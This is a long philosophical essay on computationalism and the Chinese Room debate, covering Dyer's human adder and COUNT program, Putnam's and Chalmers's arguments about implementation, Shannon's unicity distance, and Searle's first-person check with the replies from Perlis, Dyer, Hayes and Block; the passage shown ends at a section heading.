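*Intentionality and Computationalism*, the article by Dyer that Harnad was answering in 1990, describes an adder made of people. Dyer takes the adding circuit out of a hand calculator and replaces each component with a person standing on a football field. A raised hand is a 1 and a lowered hand is a 0. People who stand in for a length of wire are told to raise a hand a few seconds after the person in front does, and then to drop it. When the sum is finished, Dyer asks each person what the group as a whole has been doing. None of them knows, because they have only been raising and lowering their arms according to the rules. Dyer thinks it would be absurd to conclude that no addition took place.

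Dyer's example parodies the Chinese Room. He says that Searle asks one component whether it understands and applies the answer to the whole system, and that the same reasoning would "prove" that a calculator cannot add. He then enlarges the example until billions of people play the parts of neurones, and says that human-style addition would occur there too.

Hayes cannot easily use Dyer's example of a field full of people who have read and accepted instructions, because he thought it was a mistake to say that human clerks could make up a computer. Under Harnad's looser standard, it does not matter what moves the beads, so the field can count as an adder.

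The field does show that a system can do something that none of its parts knows about, so we cannot infer from a part's ignorance that the whole lacks an ability. This is a good reply to the version of the Chinese Room in which Searle is one component among several, but once he has memorised everything, he is no longer just a component. It also gives no positive reason to think that the whole understands. Dyer can show that the field adds by comparing its output with the right answer, but he has not said what the equivalent would be for understanding.

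Addition also needs a code, and Dyer supplied one when he said that a raised hand is a 1. In a common textbook design, each column of the four-bit adder takes five gates, so twenty people could act out the gates and nine more could hold the inputs. A spectator who counts lowered hands as 1s would read the inputs as 12 and 10 and the output as 23. Whether the people are computing *x* + *y* or *x* + *y* + 1 depends on the code someone is using, or on what the organisers have connected the field to.

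If a field of billions understood that slugs eat lettuces, it should presumably still understand this after the spectators changed their code or went home. A computationalist can reply that understanding depends on the pattern of causes and effects among the hands, which is the same on either reading. That may be right, but then understanding is less like addition than Dyer's example requires, because the pattern counted as adding 3 and 5 only together with a code. The field shows that a system can do something without anybody in it knowing what the system is doing. It doesn't show whether a system can understand something through its pattern alone.

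### Whether machines add at all

Dyer took it as obvious that the calculator adds, but the philosopher Fred Dretske denied it. *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske, 1986) distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. On this view, a cook times an egg with a sandglass, but the sandglass only lets sand fall. Dretske holds that a computer likewise only manipulates electrical impulses that people have assigned numerical meanings to. For the symbols to carry information in the proper sense, they would have to matter to the thing manipulating them.

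Dretske had made a related argument a year earlier in his address *Machines and the mental* (1985). His main example, in the passages Beckermann quotes in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, was a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. A state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is present, and that state makes the tail move. But Dretske says that the state's meaning plays no part in explaining the movement. If he himself smells marijuana and wags a finger, he says, he does it because of what his own internal state means. He thinks machines are like the dog in this respect.

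The adder fits this description well. Its output wires settle at HLLL whether the inputs mean 3 and 5, 12 and 10, or nothing at all. A full explanation of the output need not mention the numbers.

Beckermann doubts that people are any different. In his view a sign's meaning never does anything by itself. It affects a person's behaviour only because she associates it with the sign. He imagines a dog called Hasso whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. One day the owner starts ringing it only when it rains. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that Hasso's behaviour depends on what he has learned to connect with the bell, and that animals can make such connections as well as people can. If he is right, Dretske drew his line in the wrong place, but the simple adder still falls on the opposite side from people and animals because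 it cannot learn to connect anything with its voltages.

In a 1991 debate, *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), Hauser sets out a short argument about his calculator, which he calls Cal. Calculating is thinking, and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people reject the conclusion, and he challenges them to say which premise is false. Dretske would deny that Cal calculates because, on Hauser's account, he thought that computers' symbols lack the causal links, through perception, that connect a person's word "dog" with dogs.

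Hauser answers that this works badly for numbers, which nobody can see or touch. If the requirement is only to be able to apply numerals to things by counting them, it is easy to meet. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, and Hauser thinks Cal could count key presses.

Commenting on the argument, the computer scientist William Rapaport pointed out that an ordinary pocket calculator cannot count key presses. He still thought that Cal calculates, since it follows a procedure for arithmetic and connects the numerals on its buttons with its internal states. He objected to the word "thinks", but was willing to say that Cal thinks in a weak sense, which requires only one mental ability. In a strong sense, thinking requires most of the mental abilities a person has, roughly enough to pass the Turing Test, and Cal falls far short of that.

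Rapaport also described someone who has never learned to add but can work a calculator. She adds by pressing the buttons, but she can truthfully say she doesn't know how to add. Cal lacks more than she does, because it doesn't know what adding is or what the number 1 is, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer.

Much of the disagreement about whether machines add is about what "add" means. Calculators add if adding means turning numerals into the numeral for their sum, under a code that someone uses, but not if it means working with numbers that matter to whoever is doing the sum. Which definition we choose makes little difference to whether machines understand. Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state, and denies that his argument shows Cal is a conscious or unified self.

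### COUNT

Rapaport thought that a computer programmed with a full theory of arithmetic, and able to set its own problems and interpret its own results, would escape the objection that its symbols mean something only to people. Dyer had described a program of roughly this kind, called COUNT, in 1990. He was answering an argument, which he attributed to Searle, that a computer multiplies 7 by 9 without knowing that it is multiplying or what 63 means. Dyer agreed that this is true of an ordinary computer, but he thought that programmers could supply the missing knowledge with the methods of the time.

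COUNT stores its knowledge in schemas, which are structured records of information on a topic, linked in a network. Some schemas cover numbers, operations such as counting and comparing, and the difference between a numeral and the quantity it stands for. Others hold facts, for instance that 4 is even. Still others specify what an operation requires. Counting a set of objects, for example, requires pairing them with the numerals in ascending order. An "episodic memory" records events, such as the last time COUNT counted to a hundred. A dictionary connects English words with the schemas, and other programs interpret questions and compose replies.

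When someone asks for 7 × 9, COUNT retrieves the schemas for multiplication, for number, and for 7 and 9. In Dyer's words, it "realizes" that the question is about an operation on two numbers and decides how to answer. It looks up 63 in its memory instead of multiplying, much as people who know their tables do, and it may also bring up the last time it multiplied something. The user can then ask it other questions, including how to tell even numbers from odd ones and what it thinks of the number 63. Dyer expected that as COUNT's concepts came closer to a person's, people would be less inclined to say that it did not know what it was doing.

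Dyer also explains what it would mean for COUNT to know that it knows something. COUNT cannot inspect the programs that run it, just as people cannot inspect their neurones. But people have some knowledge about their knowledge, according to Dyer, and a program has this to the extent that some of its schemas refer to other schemas. COUNT might have one schema holding the product of 7 and 9, and another recording that this product is stored and does not need to be worked out. Dyer says that if knowing that one knows requires anything more than this, apart from a lot of automatic processing, Searle's side should specify what.

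Harnad replied that COUNT adds nothing to the discussion. It replaces a system people can interpret as understanding Chinese with one they can interpret as understanding arithmetic. Labels such as "knowledge", "episodic memory" and "deciding" all come from Dyer, so one label is not evidence for another. Harnad thought that knowing that one knows would be "a piece of cake" to explain once someone had explained how anything sees, wants or thinks. In his view, Dyer had either assumed that COUNT already had these basic states or was attributing higher ones to it without them.

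Harnad is right about the higher states. Many calculators show a small plus sign while an addition is pending, so one state of the machine records another, but nobody takes the plus sign for self-knowledge. Dyer's schemas would do much more. They would let COUNT report, before calculating, whether it had the product of 17 and 23 stored or would have to work it out, which no ordinary calculator can do. But a record of a record amounts to knowing that one knows only if the first record was already knowledge, and that is the point in dispute.

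Dyer makes two claims when he uses a label such as "episodic memory", and Harnad's objection holds only against the second. The first is that some part of the program stores what happens and retrieves it later. An engineer could check this by removing that part and asking COUNT when it last multiplied two numbers. If its answers were as accurate as before, the label would be wrong. This is a test in the same sense as Gabbiani's measurements, and it takes the engineer out of the hermeneutic circle. The second claim is that COUNT remembers, as a person does, and removing parts does nothing to establish that.

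In 1990 nobody could run even the engineer's test, because COUNT existed only as a description. Dyer could point to working prototypes that answered questions about short stories and newspaper editorials, but he had stipulated everything COUNT could do. Its stipulated successes are not evidence of anything, because it had no chance to fail. Even a working COUNT would have provided less evidence than its conversation suggested. If it said that 4 is even because a programmer had typed in that fact, the answer would mainly show that the programmer knew it.

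Dyer showed that a calculator lacks much of what people have when they know about numbers, and he made it plausible that a program could have much of it. His prediction that people would stop denying that COUNT knew what it was doing has probably proved correct. But it concerns how observers react, and Harnad had argued that such reactions are unreliable when a system is easy to interpret. Harnad gave a good reason not to infer understanding from Dyer's description. His case that COUNT would lack understanding rests on two other arguments in the same reply: Searle's report that he understands no Chinese, and Harnad's own claim that grounding is as necessary to thinking as being airborne is to flying.

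## Whether coherence singles out one interpretation

Harnad complained that all of COUNT's labels came from Dyer. How much this matters depends on how free Dyer was to choose them. If he could have read the same program equally well as playing chess or planning a wedding, we would learn something about Dyer from his reading but very little about the program. He discovered his reading if it is the only one that fits. Philosophers have argued for something close to each extreme.

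### A rock that runs any program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed list of states and a table of which state follows which. Putnam had given computationalism its modern form in the 1960s, as Bishop and Nasuto recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), but he now thought this result ruined it. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the argument at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) before attacking it.

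A rock watched from 12:00 to 12:04 seems to do nothing, but radiation and gravity keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. An observer labels the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on. To interpret the rock as an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, the observer groups s1 and s3 as A, and s2 and s4 as B.

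| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Observer's group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | s1 or s3 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | s2 or s4 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | s1 or s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | s2 or s4 | B |

The rock has gone through ABAB, as the automaton requires. If the automaton had gone through ABCA instead, the observer would have grouped s1 with s4. The method works for any sequence of any length (Putnam's example ran for seven minutes). If running the right program is enough for a mind, the rock has every mind that a program of this kind could produce.

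Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind his desk was running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is not part of a thing's physics and exists only relative to an observer. In the 1992 symposium, Hayes called this the same mistake as treating a passive abacus as a computer. Harnad's argument does not need a claim as strong as Searle's, because it concerns only symbol systems.

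Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw the line between natural and unnatural states precisely enough to decide what has a mind, which weakens the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a natural state of anything. An easier objection is that the observer does all the computing. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the whole numbers "implement" any machine in the same way, if someone pairs the machine's first step with 1, its second with 2, and so on. The pairing only lists the steps. The observer has to work out separately what the automaton does at 12:04, and then put the rock's next state in the group that gives the right answer.

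### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers's own objection is that whether the rock implements the automaton depends partly on what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Whenever it is in an A state, however it got there, it must go into a B state. The observer drew up the two groups of states from one uneventful run, so if a dog had knocked the rock over at 12:02, its state in the next minute might have belonged to neither group.

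Most automata also have states that a particular run never reaches. If the table has an entry for C followed by D, the rock must have a physical state for C that would lead to one for D, and Putnam's method doesn't provide these states. It matches only the trace of a single run, a point that Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke.

Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument by adding a clock, which goes through its states in order whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it is given. The clock makes the transitions reliable. The dial supplies the missing states, so that setting 1 can stand for a run through A and B and setting 2 for a run through C and D. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that has no inputs. Such objects are common, since marks on a rock would do as a dial.

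Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. He says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but that it would not be a cognitive system because it could not have gone any other way.

When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on both its present state and the input. To implement it, an object must respond correctly to every combination of the two, including combinations that never come up. A clock cannot do this because it goes through the same states whatever its input. The four-bit adder, with its carry-in wire held low, has 256 possible pairs of inputs. Someone who has watched it add 3 and 5 has seen only one of them, but calling it an adder implies that it would also add the other 255 correctly.

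Even this leaves a loophole, because a device that records all its inputs never reaches the same state by two routes. An observer can therefore again group its states at will, provided that its outputs are right. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If someone adds a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it as long as we treat each state as a single undivided thing.

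Chalmers therefore divides the states into parts. In his "combinatorial-state automaton", each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of the parts' states. A device with only twenty two-way switches has 1,048,576 combinations. Putnam's method could satisfy this condition only if every part kept a record of every other part. In a device with three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition ought to exclude it, but no rock or wall is remotely like it.

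This rules out the rock and the wall as examples. Had someone pressed a different key, the states of Searle's wall would almost certainly not have changed as WordStar requires. But Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one automaton. A computer can run two programs at once, and if each were sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks that cases of simultaneous implementation count against the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind.

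Chalmers's condition also doesn't give symbols a meaning, because A and B are only positions in a table. The two readers of the adder, who disagreed about whether high or low voltage was 1, can agree on every fact the condition requires and still disagree about which numbers went in. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story, and the harder half is to show that minds arise from the organisation it describes.

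Mark Bishop, a computer scientist, attacked the condition itself. In the abstract of *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he sets aside Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This raises the question of why steps that never happen should matter to a mind. Chalmers mentions a similar puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that is idle at the moment changes what the system computes, yet it is hard to believe that it changes the system's experience.

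That question is awkward for anyone who thinks experience consists in computing. It is less awkward for an observer who wants to know whether a reading fits, because observers test a reading by trying something new. They can do this with the gardening program by asking it about snails, but they have no way to ask the rock anything.

### Some computation or every computation

In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, a commentary on Harnad first published in 1993, Dietrich (2001) welcomes the conclusion that every process is a computation, which sounds like Putnam's. He takes the argument from Chris Fields. Nobody can measure a process with unlimited precision, because beyond some point the measurement disturbs the process and noise swamps the result. People can therefore distinguish at most as many states as there are whole numbers, and some program will describe how the process moves among them.

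Harnad and Searle said that if everything computes, it is empty to say that thinking does. Dietrich answers that "everything is made of atoms" is not an empty claim, because finding a keyboard not made of atoms would refute it. Computationalism could also be refuted. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Dietrich says computationalism would be false if people's thinking involved solving problems equivalent to that one.

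Dietrich's claim is much weaker than Putnam's. Putnam claims that a rock implements every automaton, while Dietrich claims that it performs only computations that describe what rocks do, so Dietrich has no reason to credit it with a mind. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that even Putnam's claim need not make implementation trivial if we always call something a computation relative to a way of regarding it that the context supplies.

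The argument from measurement is weak, however, because it draws a conclusion about a thing from a limit on how people can describe it. Surveyors may be able to map a coast only to the nearest metre, but that does not mean the coast consists of metre-long pieces. Dietrich also says that computation is "fully semantical", and that Harnad begs the question by defining it in terms of shapes. He supports these claims mostly by referring readers to earlier work, including his own and Dyer's. Without that further argument, an observer cannot infer from the ubiquity of computation whether a particular machine's symbols mean anything.

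### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published in March 2026, revives the claim that computation depends on an observer. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). The paper is about consciousness rather than understanding, but its argument rests on what makes something a symbol.

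Lerchner thinks people confuse a physical event, a transistor settling at a stable voltage, with someone's interpretation of that voltage as a 1. The interpreter treats 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol, although they differ physically. Lerchner calls this step "alphabetization" and the person who performs it the "mapmaker". He argues that a mapmaker must already have experiences, from which it has formed concepts to attach to the voltages. He concludes that consciousness has to exist before computation can, and that no amount of computation could produce it.

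To show that the physics doesn't favour one interpretation of the symbols over another, he imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. The series represents Beethoven's Fifth under one interpretive key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of share prices under a third.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai agree that labels belong to the observer and that consciousness could not depend on them. But once engineers have fixed which voltages count as high, the device determines whether a high voltage opens the next gate. A single series of voltages can be read in many ways, they say, whereas a working mechanism would go through different series if someone interfered with it in different ways. Any computational property that matters to consciousness must stay the same when the labels change, as a triangle keeps its angles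 when someone swaps the axes of the graph. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives much the same answer to Putnam.

Bishop and his co-author Slawomir Nasuto defend Lerchner by arguing that someone still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system's boundary lies. They also argue that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both fall under, and a mapmaker has to say which machines belong to it. They think a description tied closely to the mechanism is still a map, though a better one.

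They are right that describing a mechanism involves choices, but so does describing a river, and where we say the estuary begins doesn't change how the water flows. Lerchner's stronger conclusion also depends on how he defines the states of a computation. He treats them as concepts, such as "Red", which exist only in someone who has had experiences. If so, only someone with experiences can link a voltage to one of them. But Chalmers's states A and B are not concepts, and a machine can pass from one to the other without anyone having a concept in mind.

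Ma and Kanai therefore have the stronger argument about whether observers create a machine's causal organisation. But they describe their requirements as necessary, not sufficient, for consciousness, and they no longer rely on the labels. Neither side gives an observer grounds to infer understanding from how well the labels fit.

### Breaking a code

Codebreakers find that interpreters have far less freedom than Putnam or Searle supposed. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another throughout a message. The message XYX could be "did", "eye" or "pop", but a message several lines long hardly ever makes sense in two ways. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate how long a message must be for the ambiguity to disappear, a length cryptographers call the unicity distance.

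The key to such a cipher is a rearrangement of the 26 letters. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so the uncertainty about which one the sender used is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

If every string of letters made sense, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is much more predictable than that. A *q* nearly always has a *u* after it, and most readers could finish "slugs ate the lettu". On a common estimate, a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits. The remaining 3.2 bits are redundancy, and redundancy is what exposes a wrong key, because a wrong key usually turns the message into gibberish. Dividing the uncertainty by the redundancy gives the unicity distance:

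88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 27.6, or about 28 letters

Each further letter cuts the number of wrong keys that still give plausible English to roughly a ninth, since 2^3.2 is about 9.

| Length of message | Wrong keys expected to survive |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 letters | about 22 million |
| 28 letters | about 0.4 |
| 40 letters | about 10⁻¹² |

These averages overstate the ambiguity of short messages, because many of the surviving keys differ only in how they decode letters that the message doesn't contain. But the number of surviving keys falls so steeply as the message gets longer that, by the end of a short paragraph, a reading that makes sense is almost certainly the right one.

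The philosophers John Haugeland and Daniel Dennett both used code-breaking as a model for interpreting minds and machines. An interpreter who can make sense of nearly everything a complicated system does is unlikely to find a second, quite different interpretation that works as well. If so, the interpreter cannot give the system's behavior whatever meaning he likes.

This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the two interpreters use different kinds of key. The cryptographer's key stays the same size while the message grows. Suppose the sender chose a fresh random substitution for every letter, as in a one-time pad. Each letter would then add 4.7 bits to the uncertainty about the key and remove only 3.2, so a longer message would not resolve the ambiguity. Any message of the right length would remain possible. Putnam's groups are a key of this sort, because the observer adds an entry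 for every minute that passes. Coherence constrains an interpreter who fixes a short key and keeps to it.

Almost any series of numbers could be share prices, so the financial reading of Lerchner's melody has little redundancy and rules out few keys. The backwards melody is only the first reading reversed. It would be far more surprising if a long series of voltages gave Beethoven's Fifth under one short key and a sensible letter about slugs under another.

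However, a longer run rules out a rival reading only if that reading would eventually fail to fit the machine's behavior, and both readings of the adder always fit.

### The only reading of a notebook

Suppose a gardener dies and leaves a notebook with forty pages written in a substitution cipher. Her niece breaks the cipher and finds that the pages are about slugs. By Shannon's reckoning, there is no serious chance that they are about something else, and the niece did not invent their meaning. But the notebook did not understand slugs before or after she broke the cipher. Her reading is correct because her aunt knew English and wrote down what she thought about slugs.

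An interpretation can therefore be the only one that fits and still mean nothing to the thing interpreted. The gardening program's letters also have only one sensible reading, but English speakers settled what "slug" means long before anyone wrote the program. The uniqueness of the reading shows that the letters are not noise, but it leaves open whether the program understands them, like the aunt, or doesn't, like the notebook.

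A computationalist will say that the notebook is a poor comparison because it cannot respond. Its forty pages stay the same whatever anyone asks, so it fails Chalmers's condition, as the videotape does. In the symposium, Hayes said that computers were revolutionary because the meanings of the symbols people put into them systematically influence their behaviour, which was true of no earlier technology. But Lerchner, like Dretske, holds that the symbols' meanings play no part in what the machine does.

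Whoever is right about that, responding correctly is not enough for understanding either. If a clerk enters an extra hour of overtime into a payroll program, the program adds the right amount to the employee's pay, and it would have done so for any other number of hours. After a year of payslips, with names, dates and tax codes, nobody could read its records as a chess tournament and make equally good sense of them. The program meets both Chalmers's condition and the code-breaker's, but hardly anyone would say it knows what a wage is.

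## Searle's first-person check and the replies to it

We cannot tell from a year of payslips whether a payroll program knows what a wage is. The only sure way to find out whether something has a mind is to be that thing, and we cannot be anything other than ourselves. But in 1990 Harnad argued that computationalism allows one exception, and that this exception offers a way out of the hermeneutic circle.

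### Searle's periscope

If computationalists are right, someone could move a mental state to another machine by copying the program, which Harnad calls "teleportability". A person can be one of those machines, so once Searle has memorised the Chinese program, he can report whether running it makes him understand Chinese. He says it doesn't. Harnad named this check "Searle's Periscope" because it gives a glimpse of what is normally hidden in other minds.

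The inference relies on a point about programs that Harnad spelled out in 2001. If all implementations of a program are equivalent, then they all have or lack the same computational properties. If a chess program finds a forced mate in four moves on a laptop, it will find the same mate on a mainframe, or when a clerk works through it with a pencil. The laptop and the clerk will give off different amounts of heat, but heat isn't a computational property. Computationalists hold that understanding is one, so if it is absent when Searle runs the program, it should also be absent when the computer runs it.

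In the 1992 symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Harnad set the argument out in four steps:

1. Suppose computationalism is true, so that every implementation of the right program understands Chinese.
2. Suppose Searle himself implements that program.
3. Searle would not understand Chinese, and neither would anyone or anything else in him.
4. So we should reject computationalism.

Harnad said that both denials in step 3 were intuitive judgements about plausibility, not proofs. He mentioned three ways in which step 3 could be false. Handling the symbols might make Searle consciously understand Chinese, create a second conscious mind in him that he knew nothing about, or make him understand Chinese unconsciously. Harnad accepted that all three were logically possible but found none of them believable.

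Harnad acknowledged in 2001 that the periscope works only if understanding is conscious. Otherwise, Searle could understand Chinese without being able to report it. People sometimes know things they can't call to mind, such as a phone number they can still dial. Harnad thought that exchanging unreadable letters for a lifetime was closer to sleepwalking and nothing like remembering a number this way. He had earlier objected to Dyer that only things with conscious minds have unconscious mental processes, but this doesn't rule out unconscious understanding in Searle, who has a conscious mind. In the symposium he therefore added that unconscious understanding must at least be able to become conscious, and said that Searle's could not. Anyone who defines understanding as a competence will reject that condition.

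The check also applies only to systems that do nothing but compute. If a robot's understanding depends partly on its camera, Searle cannot become the whole system by memorising rules, so we learn nothing about the robot from his report. Harnad sees this as an advantage, because he thinks robots of the right kind might have minds. The argument also leaves open the possibility that a computer understands because of something other than its program, such as its material, though computationalism would then be false.

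### A mind at another level

Perlis accepted that Searle would not understand Chinese but denied that this was a problem for computationalists. Engineers distinguish several levels of activity in a computer. At the lowest, the processor steps through microcode, the built-in routines that carry out machine-language instructions. Programs in more readable languages run on top of machine language. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Perlis described computationalism as the thesis that a mind arises at a higher level of this kind, out of lower-level work that need not involve that mind. On this view, Searle's neurones do the lower-level work that produces his mind. When Searle runs the program, he does such work for another mind, which he can't observe because higher levels are not visible from lower ones. The thesis therefore predicts that he will report no understanding of Chinese.

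Perlis called the additional mind Virtual Jah-Sur and imagined it speaking as well as writing. Searle would painstakingly move his mouth, aware only that he was following instructions to make odd noises. Virtual Jah-Sur would know that the noises were Mandarin words but would be unaware of Searle's effort.

Harnad objected that nobody had shown that the brain produces a mind by running a program. The brain might rely on quite different processes, even building proteins. If so, Searle would not be doing for Virtual Jah-Sur what his neurones do for him. Perlis agreed that this was possible. He said he was trying only to show that Searle had not disproved computationalism, not to prove it.

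The two men also used the word "virtual" differently. To a computer scientist, a virtual machine is a real pattern of activity in a physical one. Someone can play real games on a virtual games console running on a laptop, for example. To Harnad, a virtual mind is only a symbol system that people can interpret as if it had a mind. Calling Jah-Sur virtual therefore doesn't settle whether understanding is more like a furnace's heating or a Macintosh's word processing.

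Searle had tried to rule out a second mind in 1980. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his reason, that "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". He argued that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him. This assumes that a part must lack any ability that the whole person lacks, which isn't generally true. Few people can tell how much sugar is in their blood, but cells in the pancreas respond to it. Harnad would rightly say that those cells don't understand anything. Still, Searle needs some further reason to conclude that nothing inside him understands Chinese just because he doesn't.

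### Two personalities in one brain

Dyer had made a similar reply, the "split levels" reply, in 1990. The English speaker, P, believes in democracy and knows little about China. The program gives rise to a Chinese-speaking personality, CP, who believes in communism and knows a lot about Chinese culture. P answers people who write in English, CP answers people who write in Chinese, and neither can follow the other's correspondence. Dyer asks why we should deny that CP exists just because P claims no knowledge of CP.

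He compares this with ordinary software, using a hypothetical program written in the programming language Lisp that answers English questions about Lisp. Asked "What is CAR?", the program answers that CAR is a function that returns the first element of a list. If someone types the same question directly into the Lisp interpreter, the software that executes Lisp commands, they get an error message about an unbound variable. The interpreter cannot answer the question, even though it carries out every step of the program's answer.

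Dyer concludes that the program has some knowledge of Lisp and the interpreter has none. His example shows that an ability can exist at one level and be missing from the level below. It does not show whether that ability amounts to understanding, and anyone who doubted that COUNT understood arithmetic will also doubt that this program understands Lisp.

Dyer's best example applies the Chinese Room to our own brains. Suppose we read in *Science* that a tiny, highly intelligent creature controls all our neurones. It samples the signals coming into each one, consults a big book of instructions and decides what the neurone should send out. The creature says it has no idea what it is doing. Dyer thinks it would be absurd to conclude from this that we had never understood English.

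Harnad dismissed Dyer's comparisons with neurones as irrelevant, saying that neurones are not symbol systems and that Searle's argument applies only to symbol systems. This does not fully answer the story of the creature, because the creature does follow rules. Harnad could add that our neurones would still fire and connect us to real eyes and hands, so the creature would be only one part of a system that does more than compute. That would explain how we could still understand English. But he would then be admitting that work done by somebody who does not understand it may still produce understanding in somebody else.

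The story has its own weakness, however. We each know that we understand English before we hear about the creature. This gives us a reason independent of any theory to believe in the upper level, but we have no such reason to believe in CP.

Dyer listed three possibilities for a brain that supports both personalities. They might take turns, like programs sharing a processor, occupy different regions, or merge into a new form of consciousness that was neither P nor CP. If they take turns, P does not exist while CP is reading a letter, so P's later report is worthless as testimony about that time. Taking turns fits Dyer's version of the story, in which P has practised so much that the work has become automatic, but not a version in which Searle is awake and bored throughout.

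Harnad complained that Dyer had left out a fourth outcome, in which Searle acquires no new personality and just manipulates meaningless symbols. He said that multiple personality comes from early sexual abuse, and that memorising a lot of symbols can cause no mental state except intense boredom, perhaps with a headache.

Dyer's (1990) rejoinder, *Finding lost minds*, appeared in the same issue of the journal. Three years later Dyer cited it and his original article in support of the point about Lisp. The point was that nobody expects an interpreter to understand what the program running on it understands, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese should surprise no one. Harnad answered by asking whether to trust Searle's report that nobody in there understands Chinese, or the symbols he writes, which people who can read them interpret as saying that somebody does.

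We could believe both P and CP, at least if Searle claims only what he knows. P's "I don't understand Chinese" contradicts CP's "I do" only if both statements are about the same person. But CP's claim is poor testimony. A program that could pass the Turing Test in Chinese would claim to understand Chinese whether or not it did, so the claim adds nothing to whatever evidence passing the test provides.

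### Whether Searle runs the program

Hayes rejected the argument at step 2. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, he said that a man who consciously works through the rules is only simulating an implementation, like a programmer tracing faulty code with pencil and paper. The programmer notes that *x* is now 17 and works out which command comes next, but the code doesn't cause her to do this, and she can stop whenever she likes. Hayes thought that she, like a person moving the beads of an abacus, was the wrong kind of cause for the steps to count as running the program. If Searle isn't running the program, computationalists have no reason to expect anything in him to understand Chinese, so it doesn't matter what he reports.

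Hayes allowed that Searle really would be running the program in one case, if he absorbed the rules so thoroughly that he no longer had to think about them. But the program would need his hearing, speech and attention, so Hayes expected him to fall into a kind of coma whenever someone spoke to him in Chinese. As a test, Hayes proposed asking Searle "How's it going?" in English while waiting for his reply in Chinese. If Searle snaps that he is trying to keep track of all these rules, he is simulating the program. If he asks in Chinese what those strange noises are, the program has taken over, and a second personality is the natural explanation.

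Block replied that a person can become a mechanism that obeys a set of rules by deciding to obey them, and doesn't need to be in a coma to do so. If Searle says "Shut up" in English, he is still an implementation, though a defective one. Hayes asked when the defect was supposed to have appeared. Telling people to be quiet might be a sensible way for Searle to protect his memory of the Chinese symbols, just as a computer may flash its screen if someone touches the keyboard while it is busy.

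Perlis sided with Block. He pointed out that when a Macintosh puts one program aside to work on another, nobody says the first was never running. He also thought that Virtual Jah-Sur would not survive if Searle fell into a coma, because an unconscious Searle couldn't follow the rules. Perlis's position therefore requires Searle to be awake, whereas Hayes accepts a second mind only once Searle has been overpowered.

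Computationalists ought to agree with Block. Hayes's criterion is that someone can explain in completely physical terms how a system works and how the meanings of its symbols influence what it does, and he says that we can't yet do this for people. But most computationalists believe that people are physical mechanisms, in which case such an explanation of Searle exists even though nobody has found it. Whether Searle is running a program can hardly depend on the progress of neuroscience. Chalmers's condition for implementation, that a system must respond correctly to every combination of state and input, doesn't exclude people either. Searle could meet it if he were conscientious enough, though if he kept abandoning the task he would fail for the same reason as an unreliable computer.

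A year after the symposium, Hayes (1993) argued in *Computers Don't Follow Instructions* that the strict doctrine of implementation-independence was a caricature. Nobody thinks the hardware is irrelevant to passing the Turing Test, he said, since a machine might be too slow to hold a conversation. He compared the symbols at the lowest level of a computer to the holes in the cards that control a mechanical loom, which move the machinery without anything having to read them. He also argued that Searle's trick would fail even if it were legitimate. Searle plays the central processor, so he shows at most that the processor doesn't understand Chinese, and nobody had claimed that it did.

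Harnad replied that Hayes seemed to want a mind in the machine only when there wasn't one there already. He thought that computer scientists should decide what counts as an implementation without mentioning minds, and should have done so before anyone proposed that thinking was computation. In 2001 Harnad called it special pleading to say that the computer is the right kind of implementation and Searle the wrong kind, because anyone who says so has given up implementation-independence. He did concede that if Hayes could state a criterion for implementation that wasn't arbitrary, the Chinese Room argument would need reconsidering, and so, probably, would a lot of computationalism. Hayes had admitted in the symposium that his notion of implementation was not yet exact.

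### Charges of circularity
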